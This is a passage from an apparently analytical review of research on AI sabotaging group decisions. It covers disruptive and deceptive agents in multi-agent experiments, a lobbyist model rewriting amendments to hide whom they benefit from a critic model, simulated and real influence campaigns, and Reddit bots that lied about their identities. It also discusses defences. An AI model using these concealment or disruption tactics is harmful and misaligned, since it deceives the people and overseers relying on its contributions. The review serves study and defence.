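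The same reluctance can hurt a person who speaks through an AI. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes an ongoing study of 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three senior members and one junior. In some groups, the junior could privately send an opinion to an AI, which rephrased it and posted it as its own. This was meant to let juniors disagree without risk.

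Participation rose when the AI relayed the juniors' views, but the juniors felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, so the juniors watched the group ignore their views and got no credit for them. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, the juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised. Across all conditions, about 80% of decisions went the way the seniors wanted.

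The study had only 24 groups and did not test whether the AI made decisions worse. But it suggests that an AI could interfere while appearing to help. If the blanket committee's engineer were a nervous junior, an AI could offer to pass on the warning about overheating, word it accurately and let the others dismiss it because it came from a chatbot. The meeting log would still show that someone had raised the warning.

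### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Searches of recent preprints found no experiment in which researchers told an AI to sabotage a human group's discussion, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest designs found so far each lack something important.

*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) gave an AI a preference that the human members didn't know it had. The humans were also assigned preferences, and the AI's goal was to promote a view, so this was ordinary advocacy with a concealed motive. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) covertly instructed AI agents to argue for wrong answers, but they had to persuade another AI rather than a human.

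The contrarian AI in Yan and colleagues' experiment behaved most like a saboteur, but a crude one. It checked the chat roughly every 25 seconds and spoke about half the time, so the timing of its objections was largely random. It wasn't trying to prevent a particular decision or keep a particular fact out of the discussion. Dana, by contrast, did her damage by waiting until an argument was nearly over. An AI that could choose when to speak might do more harm than this one and also seem more agreeable.

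Unlike most committees, these groups consisted largely of strangers recruited online who met only once. Discussions lasted five minutes in the charity studies, at least five in the hiring study, and ten in the studies with invented cities and undisclosed AI teammates. Such groups have no old grievances for an AI to revive, and their members don't know each other well enough to feel betrayed. These short experiments may therefore understate how far an AI could divide a group with a history.

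These experiments could also overstate the danger. Colleagues who meet every week have time to notice that one member objects to everything, and they can check a claim with someone outside the group. They would probably also be quicker to suspect a member they had never met in person.

The facilitators had little control over the agenda. The researchers chose the cities, candidates and charities in advance, and no facilitator could remove an option or decide which question came first. According to the theorems on agenda setting, a chair's power comes mostly from control over such choices, and none of these experiments gave an AI that control.

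## Experiments in which every group member is an AI model

Nobody seems to have told an AI to sabotage a human group's discussion, but several researchers have told one to sabotage a group of other AIs. These experiments cost little and don't deceive any people, and researchers can repeat the same meeting hundreds of times while changing only one member. One study ran 600 games before adding a saboteur.

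AI groups also matter in their own right because companies increasingly have several AI agents plan, write code or check results together. If the agents lose an important fact or can't agree, the people who rely on them get a bad decision or none.

### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of four, eight or sixteen agents a very simple joint decision. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of those starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. In each round, every agent announced a number with a short justification, read the others' announcements, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after fifty rounds.

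With no saboteur present, only 41.6% of the 600 games ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

Suspicion accounted for some of the failures. Some agents' instructions included a warning that malicious agents might be present, although none were. Groups running Qwen3-14B agreed 59.1% of the time with the warning and 75.4% without it, and they took roughly twice as long with it. The FBI exploited a similar weakness when it encouraged the Black Panthers' hunt for informers.

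Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four disruptive agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one disruptive agent made the rate of valid agreement collapse. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number and mostly failed to agree at all. Similarly, Stewart and colleagues' bots deadlocked human voters more easily than they won.

The voting rule can't explain why one disruptive agent did so much damage. With four disruptive agents among twelve, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop, but with one among nine, only six votes were needed and eight agents were honest. The disruptive agents were free to lie, since they were instructed to give fake reasons, but they had little to lie about because no number was better than any other. Berdoz and colleagues tested only one kind of disruptive agent and ran each setting 25 times. Their models were also small, so stronger models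 might well agree more reliably.

### Ignoring the extremes

Decades ago, computer scientists worked out how many saboteurs a group of machines that follow fixed rules can tolerate and still agree. If every machine can communicate with every other, a procedure for reaching agreement exists if and only if the group has at least 3B + 1 members, including B saboteurs. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether this theory helps language models agree. In theory, fifteen honest agents can withstand seven saboteurs, but the fifteen in the experiment, which ran a small Llama model, often failed to agree when there were only two.

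Anand and Pappas then added an old remedy in which each honest agent ignores the B lowest and B highest numbers it has received before choosing its next number. Suppose five honest agents propose 20, 22, 25, 27 and 30, while one saboteur proposes 1 and another proposes 49. With B set to 2, the filter removes 1, 20, 30 and 49, which leaves the honest agents a much narrower range to choose from: 22, 25 and 27.

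With the filter, the groups agreed in nearly every game. The filter also worked when nobody knew the true number of saboteurs. Anand and Pappas set it to remove six numbers from each end and ran ten games each with zero, two and four saboteurs. The groups agreed in every game, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of games, respectively, without the filter. Since the filter helped even with no saboteurs, some of the benefit must come from narrowing the choice. In a different network, where agents heard from only some of the others, they usually agreed without the filter, and it added little.

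The saboteurs in this experiment pushed the numbers towards 0 or 50, and the filter removes extreme values. Anand and Pappas point out that a saboteur who stayed within the honest agents' range could evade it. The filter also works only on values that can be sorted. Nobody can rank seven remarks about an electric blanket from lowest to highest, and a rule that discarded the most unusual remarks might first discard the engineer's warning about overheating.

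Training the other agents is another defence. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a disruptive member that cut agreement in a similar number game from 46% to 14%. Training the other agents against it largely removed the effect.

### Losing facts when nobody is trying to

Agreeing on an arbitrary number involves no evidence. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave groups of AI agents 65 hidden-profile tasks, the kind that Alsobay and colleagues gave to people. In one, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge.

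Across fifteen models, the groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The agents could reason from the facts but didn't bring them up. On 18 of the tasks, groups running GPT-4.1 were right 3.7% of the time, but this rose to 92.6% when every agent had to state everything it knew in its first message.

A milder rule also worked well. It required each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and the group voted only after two rounds. GPT-4.1 groups then chose correctly 80% of the time. The rule resembles the facts-first one that would probably have stopped Dana. Talking for longer did not help, and groups of seven gained almost nothing from discussion.

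To recognise sabotage, an evaluator also needs to know how many facts an honest discussion loses. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Deliberative Illusion* with a method they call DelibTrace. They had GPT-5 break the background to an issue into "atomic facts", which are short, self-contained, checkable statements, and mark a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the issue. The researchers then divided the facts among several agents, gave each agent an initial position of yes or no, and let them discuss the issue for three rounds. After each round, a model checked which facts still appeared in at least one agent's answer.

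They did this for 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. Before the discussion, the agents' answers contained almost all the facts. The table gives the share of critical facts that had disappeared after three rounds in which every agent could read all the others' answers.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 23.3% | 35.1% |
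| Qwen 3.5 | 21.7% | 28.3% |

The largest losses, about 72% of the critical facts, came when GPT-4.1 agents passed news along a chain or a branching tree instead of all reading each other's answers. Discussion caused most of the loss. GPT-4.1 agents that went through three rounds on the news stories without seeing each other's answers lost only 19.2%.

A "lost" fact is one that no longer appears in the answers, though an agent might still have produced it if asked. Any useful summary leaves something out, and the human annotators who checked GPT-5's labels agreed only moderately about which facts were critical. But the missing facts did seem to matter, because GPT-5 judged that the remaining facts would give a misleading picture of 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. A group can apparently mislead itself with true statements even when no member intends to.

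An evaluator who finds that the pillows are missing from a meeting's log therefore can't conclude that a saboteur removed them. They have to compare groups that include the suspected saboteur with otherwise identical groups that don't. If honest GPT-4.1 agents lose 68% of the critical facts in a news story, a meeting in which a saboteur raises the loss to 75% will be hard to distinguish from an ordinary bad meeting.

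Wan and colleagues made this kind of comparison using an agent that was given invented misinformation about a news story. Groups with the agent kept 19.3% of the critical facts, compared with 32.2% for groups without it, so the agent seems to have reduced the share by about 13 percentage points. Wan and colleagues instead compare the 19.3% with 46.5%, a gap of about 27 points, but the 46.5% comes from groups discussing moral dilemmas. The agent was spreading falsehoods, so a saboteur limited to the truth might have done less damage.

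The researchers also tried to reduce the loss. Agents told to be stubborn kept disagreeing but still lost facts, so continued disagreement isn't evidence that a group is using what it knows. A mixture of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts in news stories, compared with 35.7% for a mixture of GPT models. But 59.8% wasn't much better than the average of the three models working separately.

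### Amendments that hide whom they benefit

A saboteur can also manipulate a group through the wording of a proposal. *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could write legislative amendments that hid whom they benefited. An earlier version, *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (2024), describes the experiment in detail.

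Dogra and colleagues had one model play a corporate lobbyist. It received a summary of a real bill from the US Congress and a description of a real company, and wrote an amendment that would help the company without naming it. Another model played a critic, which read the amendment and a list of four to twelve companies with some connection to the bill, and had to work out which would benefit most. The experiment covered about 4,500 pairs of bills and companies.

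Critics identified the right company for 43% to 84% of first drafts, depending on the model. Guessing would have succeeded 8% to 25% of the time. Whenever the critic was right, it explained its reasoning and the lobbyist rewrote the amendment, up to twice. After the rewrites, the share of companies that critics identified fell by 14 to 42 percentage points. It fell most for the largest model, Qwen 72B, from about 84% to 41%. That model's rewritten amendments still delivered 83.5% of the intended benefits, compared with 96.1% for its first drafts. Human evaluators who checked a sample largely agreed with the automatic scoring.

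Some of this drop probably came from repeated attempts, because the lobbyist had up to three tries and stopped as soon as a draft fooled the critic. A smaller test with Qwen 14B is a fairer measure of the lobbyist's skill at concealment. Critics identified the company 78.1% of the time when the lobbyist had no instruction to conceal the benefit, and 62.1% of the time when it had one.

The lobbyist did not need to make a false statement, because an amendment proposes a rule and asserts nothing. In the paper's illustration, the lobbyist replaces a reference to research on heart disease with one to research on regenerative medicine, which still covers the company's work, but less obviously. However, the lobbyist also declared a purpose for each amendment, and the evaluators judged whether the company would benefit, not whether that purpose was honest. The experiment therefore doesn't establish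 that every draft was free of lies.

The critics had an easier job than a real committee, because they knew somebody was hiding a benefit and had a short list of suspects. But a real committee could ask who had suggested the amendment and why. Dogra and colleagues tested the lobbyist only against other models, most of them far weaker than today's. They measured whether a critic could name the company, not whether a legislature would have passed the amendment.

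### Simulated influence campaigns

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a whole social network of fifty AI agents in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other forty played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, and half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign.

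In the simplest version, the operators knew only their goal. When Orlando and colleagues also told them who their teammates were, the share of the operators' re-shares that went to each other's posts rose from 82% to 96%. Adding regular strategy votes did not raise this share further (94%). Ordinary users re-shared the average operator's post 0.75 times when operators knew only the goal, 1.02 when they knew their teammates, and 1.19 when they also voted on strategy. The number of comments hardly changed.

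Even the operators who didn't know who their teammates were mostly re-shared each other's posts, presumably because the hashtag made them easy to recognise. This kind of coordination seems to need very little instruction, whereas JTRIG's staff had to manage each alias by hand. Orlando and colleagues ran each version only three times, but *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that a later simulation with 500 agents gave consistent results.

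The simulation measured posts and hashtags, not beliefs, and Orlando and colleagues note that an agent that adopts the hashtag doesn't necessarily support the campaign. The operators were trying to promote a candidate and had no instruction to divide the other users or keep them from reaching a decision, so the simulation is evidence about propaganda more than about sabotage.

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to represent beliefs. Their main simulations had 10,000 AI "civilians" and 1,000 operators, and they compared each run with a matching run that had no operators. On a scale from 0 to 10, one campaign lowered the civilians' trust in public institutions by 0.34 more than in the matching runs. Another raised both support for eating insects and trust in Russia by 0.13.

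These figures can't show how persuasive a campaign would be, because the researchers chose the rule by which beliefs change. When a civilian sees a relevant post, a language model rates its persuasiveness. The program multiplies that rating by several other numbers, including the civilian's trust in the source and an update rate the researchers set in advance. If they doubled the update rate, the same post would move a belief twice as far, unless the belief reached the end of the scale. Opinions also became more spread out during the campaigns, but the same rule produced that result. Olejnik and colleagues state that their simulations do not estimate real-world persuasion.

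Olejnik and colleagues also measured what the civilians talked about, which doesn't depend directly on the rule. By the end of the campaign against public institutions, about 43% of the civilians' measured posts were on that topic. But they did not count such posts in the runs without operators, so nobody can tell how far the campaign changed the agenda. IO Factory is valuable mainly because its records link each change in a belief to the post that caused it and the account that published the post, which no researcher can do on a real platform.

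### What carries over to people

Li and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, since they gave three of their tasks to both human groups and groups running GPT-4.1.

| Correct answers | Humans | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, with some of the facts | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| Alone, with all the facts | 60.4% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 reasoned better than the human participants from a full set of facts, but the humans gained more from discussion. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap between the humans' performance with partial information and with full information, and a little under a third of the same gap for GPT-4.1. People and models fail at this task in the same direction, which is some reason to pilot experiments on AI groups, but the size of an effect in an AI group is a poor guide to its size among people.

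Whether a dissenting agent helps or harms a group can even depend on the model. In the same three tasks, Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to argue against the others. This roughly doubled the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups, from 23.3% to 49.2%, but reduced the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash groups from 88.9% to 30.6%. The same behavior could therefore look like help or sabotage, depending on which model was tested. These results are weak evidence of how people would respond.

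Models also conform differently from people. Wan and colleagues found that their agents' positions converged much more than people's do in real online discussions. In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the arrangement, the majority ended up with the answer the model gave when asked on its own. Agents that all run the same model start with a shared inclination, which human committees don't have. The agents also have no history, so a saboteur like Dana would have no old defeat to bring up. Experiments with AI-only groups are therefore especially weak evidence about fragmentation.

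Many of the adversaries in these experiments could also lie. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report that one persuasive agent lowered the accuracy of AI debates by 10% to 40%, but its arguments could be misleading or wrong. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a single deceiver with false evidence stopped a group from working out the facts, and honest agents kept repeating that evidence after the deceiver had left. Hu and colleagues' experiment with truthful posts is an exception, but it tested what agents came to believe rather than whether a group could decide. An adversary that can lie can also use every truthful tactic, so the other results suggest roughly how much damage is possible, but not how much a truthful adversary could do.

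None of this matters much when the group really does consist of AI agents. The main doubt then is whether newer models behave like the ones tested. Unlike the blanket committee, the owner of such a group can also rerun the whole meeting without an agent they suspect.

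## What has been seen in real influence campaigns

Influence operations are organised and usually concealed campaigns to change what a population thinks or does. Researchers know about real ones from leaks, platform data and the companies whose tools the operators used. Like the intelligence services' records, this evidence shows more about what people tried than about what worked. Researchers can't rerun a national debate without the suspected participants to measure their effect.

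### Changing the subject in China

King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found that the government's online writers hardly argued at all. Journalists and academics had long believed that the government paid these writers to argue with its critics. Chinese users called the writers the "50c party", after the 50 Chinese cents they supposedly earned for each post.

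In 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of fewer than half a million people in Jiangxi Province. Government workers had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for them, which gave King and colleagues 43,757 posts of known origin. Workers at more than 200 government agencies had written nearly all of them. King and colleagues found no sign that anyone was paid per post or that bots wrote the posts.

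About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% offered uncontroversial praise or suggestions. In a random sample of 200, none argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. King and colleagues also collected posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50c party, and 65% of those posts did argue or taunt. The public apparently suspected people who argued, but government writers rarely did.

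The posts came in bursts. Just after riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the Zhanggong authorities sent an email at 5:30 p.m. about three popular posts on the violence. By 8 p.m. they had reported to the city government that they had created hundreds of posts about local economic development, President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" and similar subjects.

King and colleagues infer that the government wanted to distract people from anything that might bring crowds onto the streets. The emails partly support this, since they contain instructions for workers to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events". But the biggest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, marked a festival for honouring the dead. People have used the festival to protest in the past, so the posts may have been a precaution, or officials may have been celebrating it.

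If the government posts enough true tributes to war heroes to push a riot out of view, it has done what Dana did when she suggested starting with the label. But King and colleagues studied what the government posted and when, not whether people stopped talking about the riot. Of the posts whose location they knew, 53% were comments on government websites, which seem a poor place to distract a potential crowd. They extrapolated their well-known estimate of 448 million posts a year for the whole country from this one district.

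### Supporting both sides in America

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation closely linked to the government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans before the 2016 presidential election. It often took both sides of a dispute. In May 2016 one of its Facebook pages, Heart of Texas, advertised a protest against the "Islamification" of Texas outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Another, United Muslims of America, advertised a rally in support of Islam at the same place and time. Real people turned up for both. Senator Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in 2017 that the agency had spent about $200 promoting the two events.

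The Internet Research Agency started an argument in Houston from another continent, without the informant in the room that the FBI had needed to inflame one in New Haven. However, the two Houston crowds were not trying to decide anything together, and a shouting match outside a building is weak evidence of lasting division.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites a more careful study of the agency's Twitter campaign, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The data came from 1,496 American Twitter users who answered surveys before and during the campaign and let researchers identify the posts in their feeds. In the last month before the election, these users had an average of four posts a day from Russian accounts in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and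 35 from politicians. The median user had none. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the agency was mostly reaching people who already favoured Donald Trump.

Users with more of these posts in their feeds did not detectably change their votes or their positions on policy. They also did not come to see the two candidates as farther apart, which was the survey's measure of polarisation. For nearly all the outcomes, the data rule out more than a small relationship. But nobody assigned the posts at random, and the researchers could see what appeared in a feed but not what the user read. The data also leave out Facebook, where the agency had organised the Houston rallies.

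### What campaigns have used AI for

Companies that sell AI models can see a campaign while its operators are still preparing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations using its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far their content spreads, from Category One (one community on one platform) to Category Six.

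| Operation | What the operators used Claude for | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Writing batches of 50 posts that looked like ordinary citizens' opinions | One |
| A French advertising agency's fake news sites | Writing and slanting stories for about 70 sites | Two |
| A Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia | Building tools to target voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
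| An exiled Iranian opposition movement | Imitating a real activist in live conversations | Two |
| Pro-Awami League fake news in Bangladesh | Inventing headlines and stories in fixed batches | Three |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Writing campaign plans, manuals and personas | Three |
| A campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Writing briefings, dossiers and testimony for the United Nations | Three |
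| A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic | Writing radio scripts, staff contracts and scoring rules for employees | Four |

The ninth case involved four people who used Claude as an editorial desk for Russian state media.

Much of this was office work, but AI also helped operators keep up convincing aliases, which JTRIG's staff had found laborious. The Iranian opposition movement's operators had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, copy his style and talk to his contacts, who apparently didn't know the account was AI-assisted. Operators also stored instructions, banned words and approved sources in files that the AI could reuse, so a new worker had less to learn.

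AI did much less to help these campaigns find an audience. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified got little visible response. State media that already had listeners or viewers achieved the widest genuine reach. For example, the Central African operation broadcast every day on an FM radio station.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports something similar about a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network. Some of its AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the difference was mostly due to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

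Some operators tried to gain credibility by using other people's reputations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute listed real experts who had never agreed to join, including some of the Council's own. Its posts still reached few people.

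### Whether any campaign set out to split or stall a group

Most of the nine operations Anthropic described promoted a government, party or client, often with fabricated stories. None appeared to be aimed mainly at stalling a decision, but a few used tactics that a saboteur could also use.

The Kenyan operator's posts included the claim that the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. In Park and Tegmark's model, a coalition can fail to form because one member misjudges its prospects, so a rumour of collapse could in principle help to cause a collapse. This rumour did not spread beyond the fake accounts and some local influencers.

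The French agency rewrote the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences, which can fragment a public. Anthropic says the agency's politics shifted depending on who was paying, so any division was probably a by-product of the business.

The clearest plan to post on both sides is among the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report. A user apparently connected to a commercial intelligence company generated posts for invented supporters and opponents of the Iranian government, and had prepared more than 255 fake accounts. Anthropic suspects the aim was to "work both sides of the conflict". The accounts might equally have been meant to win people's trust before spying on them. Anthropic banned the user at the pilot stage and does not think the accounts had gone into operation.

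One campaign made almost no false claims about its subject. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The accounts linked to genuine news stories about power prices, and many real Americans had the same complaint. A fact-checker would therefore have found little to correct except the accounts' false identities.

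OpenAI found no evidence that this campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity, and the campaign appears to have gained little genuine engagement. OpenAI interprets it as an attempt to exploit an existing debate and encourage distrust. The company is not a neutral observer, because it needs data centres and the same report describes a second network that spread false claims about ChatGPT's security. Publicity about such a campaign can also encourage distrust, because residents who object to a data centre for their own reasons may now have to prove that they aren't Chinese agents.

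Another Chinese effort tried to remove people from the discussion. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on what he called "cyber special operations". These operations involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Their tactics included mass posting, forging documents and filing abusive complaints to platforms about critics' accounts. The operations could damage a debate without persuading anyone, because if a platform suspends a critic, everyone else loses whatever that person would have told them.

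Only the Emirati campaign directly targeted a formal deliberative body. Its operator used Claude to write testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, in the name of a real Sudanese human rights organisation, and made sure that neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Anthropic says in its overview that ghost-written testimony was delivered at the Council, but in its account of this case it says it could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

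### Flooding a public consultation

When a government agency invites public comments on a proposed rule, strangers can take part in its deliberation. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. A 2021 report by the New York Attorney General concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Campaigns paid for by the broadband industry had produced more than 8.5 million comments supporting the repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student had submitted more than 7.7 million comments opposing it under invented names.

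The two sides weren't working together, but their fake comments made the totals useless as a guide to what the public wanted. The Commission repealed the rules that December by three votes to two. Its majority had proposed the repeal before the mass of fake comments arrived, so those comments probably didn't decide the outcome.

Repeated wording makes mass-produced comments easier to spot, and language models can avoid repeating it. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the government's website received. When Weiss asked people to tell the AI's comments from human ones, they did no better than guessing. He then told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments.

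In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, narrowly rejected rules that would have encouraged a move away from gas-fired furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. According to the Los Angeles Times, a consultant organised the campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. District staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, and at least three said they hadn't written to the board.

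The vote was seven to five, so two members could have reversed it by switching sides. Nobody has shown that the emails changed any member's mind, and the rules also had open opponents. There were too few replies to show how many of the 20,000 emails were sent without the sender's consent. The case does suggest how a flood of emails could influence a small body without deceiving it about furnaces. Board members who want to respect public opinion need to know how many people hold a view, and whoever sends the emails can distort their estimate.

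A flood can also use up staff time. An agency that has to look for substantive objections among 20,000 emails may miss an engineer's warning, even if every email is sincere. None of these cases included a measurement of this effect.

### The Zurich bots on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their mind, so deltas provide a record of which comments persuaded someone.

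According to the researchers' draft paper, 9% to 18% of the AI's comments earned a delta, depending on the version of the AI, compared with about 3% of comments by ordinary users. The best version tailored its arguments to the user's likely age, sex and politics, which another model guessed from their past posts. A version without this information did almost as well, at 17%. According to the draft, users never raised the possibility that an AI had written the comments.

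The AI accounts told lies about themselves as personal evidence, which a truthful saboteur could not do. One claimed to be a rape survivor, and another claimed to be a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The results therefore don't show how persuasive the accounts would have been without lying. The comparison with ordinary users may also overstate the AI's persuasiveness, because many of those users' comments took little effort.

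The bots were trying to end disagreements. They are relevant to sabotage mainly because they took part for four months in a human forum where people expected to have their views challenged, without users raising the alarm. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment afterwards. The moderators complained to the university, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

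### The dispute over effect

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether these campaigns influence public opinion. The 2016 Twitter data and the limited reach described in the AI companies' reports are both reasons to doubt that they do.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous AI swarms, in which AI-run personas coordinate and adapt with little human help, are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first, with the people supplying local knowledge and credibility. They also cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility among readers.

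One reply is that a campaign can succeed without changing anyone's opinion. In *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that the Internet Research Agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* lists saturating the information ecosystem, in addition to misleading people, among the long-term consequences of such campaigns.

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University have tried to measure one such effect. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interviewed them about eleven stories that a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 invented about President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine. In one story, his wife bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, so the researchers could follow the story by counting posts on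 X that contained both words. On average, each story accounted for about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

That is a large share for a made-up story about a shopping trip, and it is the best evidence that a modern campaign can change what people talk about. But the stories were lies, and a truthful campaign might struggle to find anything as entertaining. The keyword count also includes people who were mocking or correcting the story. And if users wrote about the jewellery in addition to their usual posts about the war, the story's share could rise without displacing other discussion.

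Linvill suggests that such talk might affect decisions because policymakers may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. A campaign could then influence a legislature without persuading the public, much as 20,000 emails might influence an air quality board. This is plausible, but the 8% figure doesn't test it.

The reply that researchers measured the wrong thing is partly right, since Dana didn't need to change her colleagues' opinions of the blanket. But it could excuse any failed campaign, because its defenders can always say the operators wanted an effect that nobody measured. The 2016 survey looked for one form of division and found no effect, but it didn't measure whether people had become too tired or distrustful to take part in politics. Researchers would need to follow the group itself, as with the groups that intelligence services targeted, and record how long it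 took to decide, who stopped contributing and which questions it dropped.

Distrust can also grow after a campaign has ended. Many Americans came to doubt the 2016 election because they believed Russian interference had decided it. The agency may therefore have gained more from its reputation than from its tweets. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure for this reason.

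### The campaigns nobody caught

All of these campaigns were discovered. Undiscovered campaigns may be better run, in which case the average reach in the companies' reports understates the average for all campaigns. But Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, so the many unremarkable failures are missing too.

Each observer also sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic can read an operator's instructions but loses sight of the operation once it goes live. Platforms restrict outside researchers' access, and, as Olejnik and colleagues note, the important signs may become clear only after a campaign has unfolded. Operators who run a model on their own computers avoid AI companies' monitoring altogether. OpenAI's Chinese law enforcement user described operations that relied on locally run models. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) relied on leaked documents to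 report that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, seemed to be using generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Fewer people may now be investigating influence campaigns, which would probably mean that fewer are found, regardless of how many are being run. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) argues that the United States has dismantled much of its capacity to counter disinformation, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. DiResta has a personal interest in the matter, because she helped to run one of the research partnerships caught up in the political fight over this work.

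The records are also poorly suited to finding sabotage of a single group. Platforms count posts, views and accounts, but they rarely know what a committee decided or failed to discuss. An AI company can train its systems to notice a request for 50 fake tweets, but a request for help with a meeting agenda looks the same whether it comes from Dana or from an honest chair. Even if investigators had caught an AI sabotaging the blanket committee, the case would have been in Category One on the Breakout Scale, because nothing the AI wrote had spread beyond the committee.

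## Who could use AI this way, and what each would need

None of the campaigns exposed so far seems to have used AI mainly to stall or split a group with a decision to make, so the case for worrying about such a campaign rests on several published threat models. These help identify what an attacker would need, but they are mostly arguments about what could happen, and they mix lying with the subtler methods that Dana used.

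### The published threat models

In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues warn of AI swarms, whose personas would also keep their identities over time. They ran no new experiment but drew on separate findings about what AI agents can do, such as coordinating without central command, mapping who talks to whom, writing in a community's own slang and testing many versions of a message on live audiences. They argue that a system combining these abilities could escape the limits of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which depended on human workers. They call the resulting harms "conditional claims that may materialize", because much depends on how platforms rank posts and moderate users.

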